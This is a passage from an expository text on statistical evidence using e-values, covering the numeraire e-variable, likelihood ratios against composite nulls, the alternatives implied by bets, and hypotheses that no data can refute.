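A bettor who has a particular alternative in mind can do better than guess λ. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, proved that for any null and any simple alternative Q there is a best e-value, which they call the *numeraire*. In finance, a numeraire is the unit for measuring other prices. If Q is true and one measures payouts in units of the numeraire's payout, no other bet against the null has an expected payout above 1.

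The numeraire also has the highest expected *logarithm* under Q, the standard that Grünwald and colleagues used. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* shows why that is a better aim than the highest expected payout. Suppose that under Q each bet pays four times the stake or nothing, with equal probability. Staking everything doubles the expected money each round, but after ten rounds the bettor is ruined with probability 1,023/1,024. Staking a third of the money each time maximises the expected logarithm, and the money typically grows by about 15% a round. (The book gives a growth factor of 4/3, but the correct factor is its square root.)

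Suppose Q has density 2x, so that a reading near 0.8 is twice as probable as one near 0.4. The numeraire against "the mean is at most 0.5" is then 2x, the bet with λ = 2. It is also the likelihood ratio of Q to the uniform distribution, which has density 1 and mean 0.5. Dividing any other e-value by 2x and averaging under Q gives that e-value's expected value under the uniform distribution. This is at most 1 because the uniform distribution belongs to the null, so 2x is the numeraire. The law of likelihood thus applies to Q and the uniform distribution, and the resulting ratio of 8.71 is a valid e-value against the entire null.

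In general, the numeraire is the likelihood ratio of Q to a single representative of the null, the one closest to Q in Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) calls it the "sole representative" and treats the null as if it were simple. The representative may be a mixture or a limit of members of the null, and its total probability may be less than 1.

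In one of Larsson and colleagues' examples, the null contains two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 1 and −1, and Q is centred on zero with much heavier tails. The representative is the average of the two normal distributions. Universal inference would instead divide by the higher of their two densities, which for a reading of 2 makes the e-value only about half as large without adding protection. So the best guaranteed measure against this null averages over its members, as a Bayesian would, but with weights determined by the problem rather than by anyone's beliefs.

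### What the bet is evidence for

An e-value measures evidence against the null without specifying which hypothesis the data favour. But *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) points out that a bet against a single distribution always implies an alternative, found by multiplying each outcome's probability by the bet's payout. For the bet against the uniform distribution with λ = 1, the implied alternative has density 0.5 + x, and the data favour it over the uniform distribution by a factor of 3.36.

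But the null contains many other distributions with a mean of 0.5, and each has its own implied alternative, whose mean exceeds 0.5 by the original distribution's variance. The e-value of 3.36 is therefore not the ratio between two stated hypotheses. One could call it a single figure that is safe to use against every member of the null, but it greatly understates the evidence against some of them. For example, it is still 3.36 against a distribution that allows only 0 and 1, although a reading of 0.9 rules that distribution out completely.

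It is also one-sided, like the e-value for Royall's trial. Reversing a likelihood ratio of 3.36 gives 1/3.36, or 0.30, but the corresponding bet against "the mean is at least 0.5" multiplies the money by 1 − (x − 0.5) each time and ends with 0.18. A badly chosen bet can lose money even when the null is false, so losing money is not evidence that the null is true. Someone who wants to support "the mean is at most 0.5" has to bet against the opposite claim.

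### Hypotheses that nothing can count against

For some nulls, no bet can provide evidence against them. Larsson and colleagues consider a single reading between 0 and 1 and the null that its value was certain in advance, whatever that value is. For each possible reading, the null includes a distribution that makes that reading certain, so no bet can pay more than 1, whatever the reading. Repeated readings help only if the null requires every reading to have the same value. If it instead says that the whole sequence was certain in advance, no data can count against it.

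No other method does better, for the same reasons as with the trick deck. The GLR always favours the hypothesis that the sequence was ordained over any rival that left the data to chance. The law of likelihood can be applied to only one ordained sequence at a time. The Bayes factor is always 1 if the prior probability of each ordained sequence equals the probability the rival gives that sequence.

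The same difficulty affects unknown theories, but only in one direction. Physicists could get evidence against general relativity without having a rival theory, because an e-value against it requires only the probabilities relativity gives to the measurements. But the hypothesis "some theory nobody has thought of is true" includes, for any set of measurements, a theory that makes them certain, so no run of successful predictions by relativity can produce an e-value above 1 against that hypothesis.
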